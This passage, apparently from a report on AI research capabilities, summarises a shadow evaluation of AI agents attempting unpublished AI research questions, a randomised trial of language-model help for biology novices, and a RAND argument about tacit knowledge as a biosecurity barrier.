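These scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 ones, because the papers and marking are different. They also don't show that a person would do better, because some papers leave out details that no reader could recover.

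### Two research questions with no published answer

Someone who reproduces a paper knows that the method worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without that knowledge. They gave an agent the central questions of two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public, then asked researchers who wrote the papers to review the agent's work. They call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about the personalities that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

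The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. It did all the engineering, which included reviewing the literature, repairing faulty chip environments, and running hundreds of experiments and checks. It avoided the loop of errors that nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck in.

The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agent's first ideas were reasonable and similar to the ones they had started with. But the agent tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for something less interesting. In one run, it planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. In the other, it gave up on all six approaches within fourteen hours and spent most of the remaining time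 defending the claim that no good method existed. In both runs, it used less than half of its model budget.

This shows poor judgement about when to trust a small experiment, which Hugging Face and OpenAI also had to decide before their large runs. An AI reviewer repeatedly told the agent that its drafts weren't good enough, and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if such reviews are reliable, developers could use them in reinforcement learning to train better research judgement. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights would then have that judgement too. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer recognises a good one.

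Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own tools. This agent found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and otherwise failed in much the same ways.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The models may also be out of date. On Prime Intellect's speedrun, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%, each less than half of Fable 5's share. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic limits its ability to do frontier AI research.

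The rejections matter less for a follower, because a rival's release has already shown which approach is worth pursuing. The follower mainly needs the engineering, which the agents could do at this scale. Their lack of judgement would be a bigger problem for a company that wanted to overtake the leader, or one whose copied method had stopped working for a reason nobody had published.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

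The agents in these tests worked entirely on computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of language-model help in which the model could only advise and people had to do the physical work. The trial was designed partly to measure the hands-on skills that written tests miss, which Collins would call somatic tacit knowledge.

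The trial had 153 novices. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with access to language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. A rough 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points either way. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the success rate, or made it much worse, without the trial being able to tell. They were also models from mid-2025. The result is good evidence that those models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, and very weak evidence that they made no difference.

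Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued in 2025 that nobody should rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier to dangerous biological work. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they think what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate capabilities, and that a model could give guidance in words on many of them. They base this partly on their exchanges with models from late 2024. Their main human example is a man without scientific training who managed difficult technical work by reading online, making choices and correcting his mistakes. He did this years before such models existed, so his case shows that a persistent amateur can sometimes manage without a teacher, but not how much a model would help.

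The trial and the RAND argument concern different steps. A model may be able to give good advice, but a beginner may not think to ask for it, may misunderstand it, or may lack the manual practice to carry it out. An agent that writes software skips those steps because it does the work itself. When its code fails, the computer returns an exact error message, and the agent can try again within seconds at little cost.

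That advantage shrinks as the work gets closer to a frontier training run, where each attempt can take months and someone still has to replace failed parts by hand.
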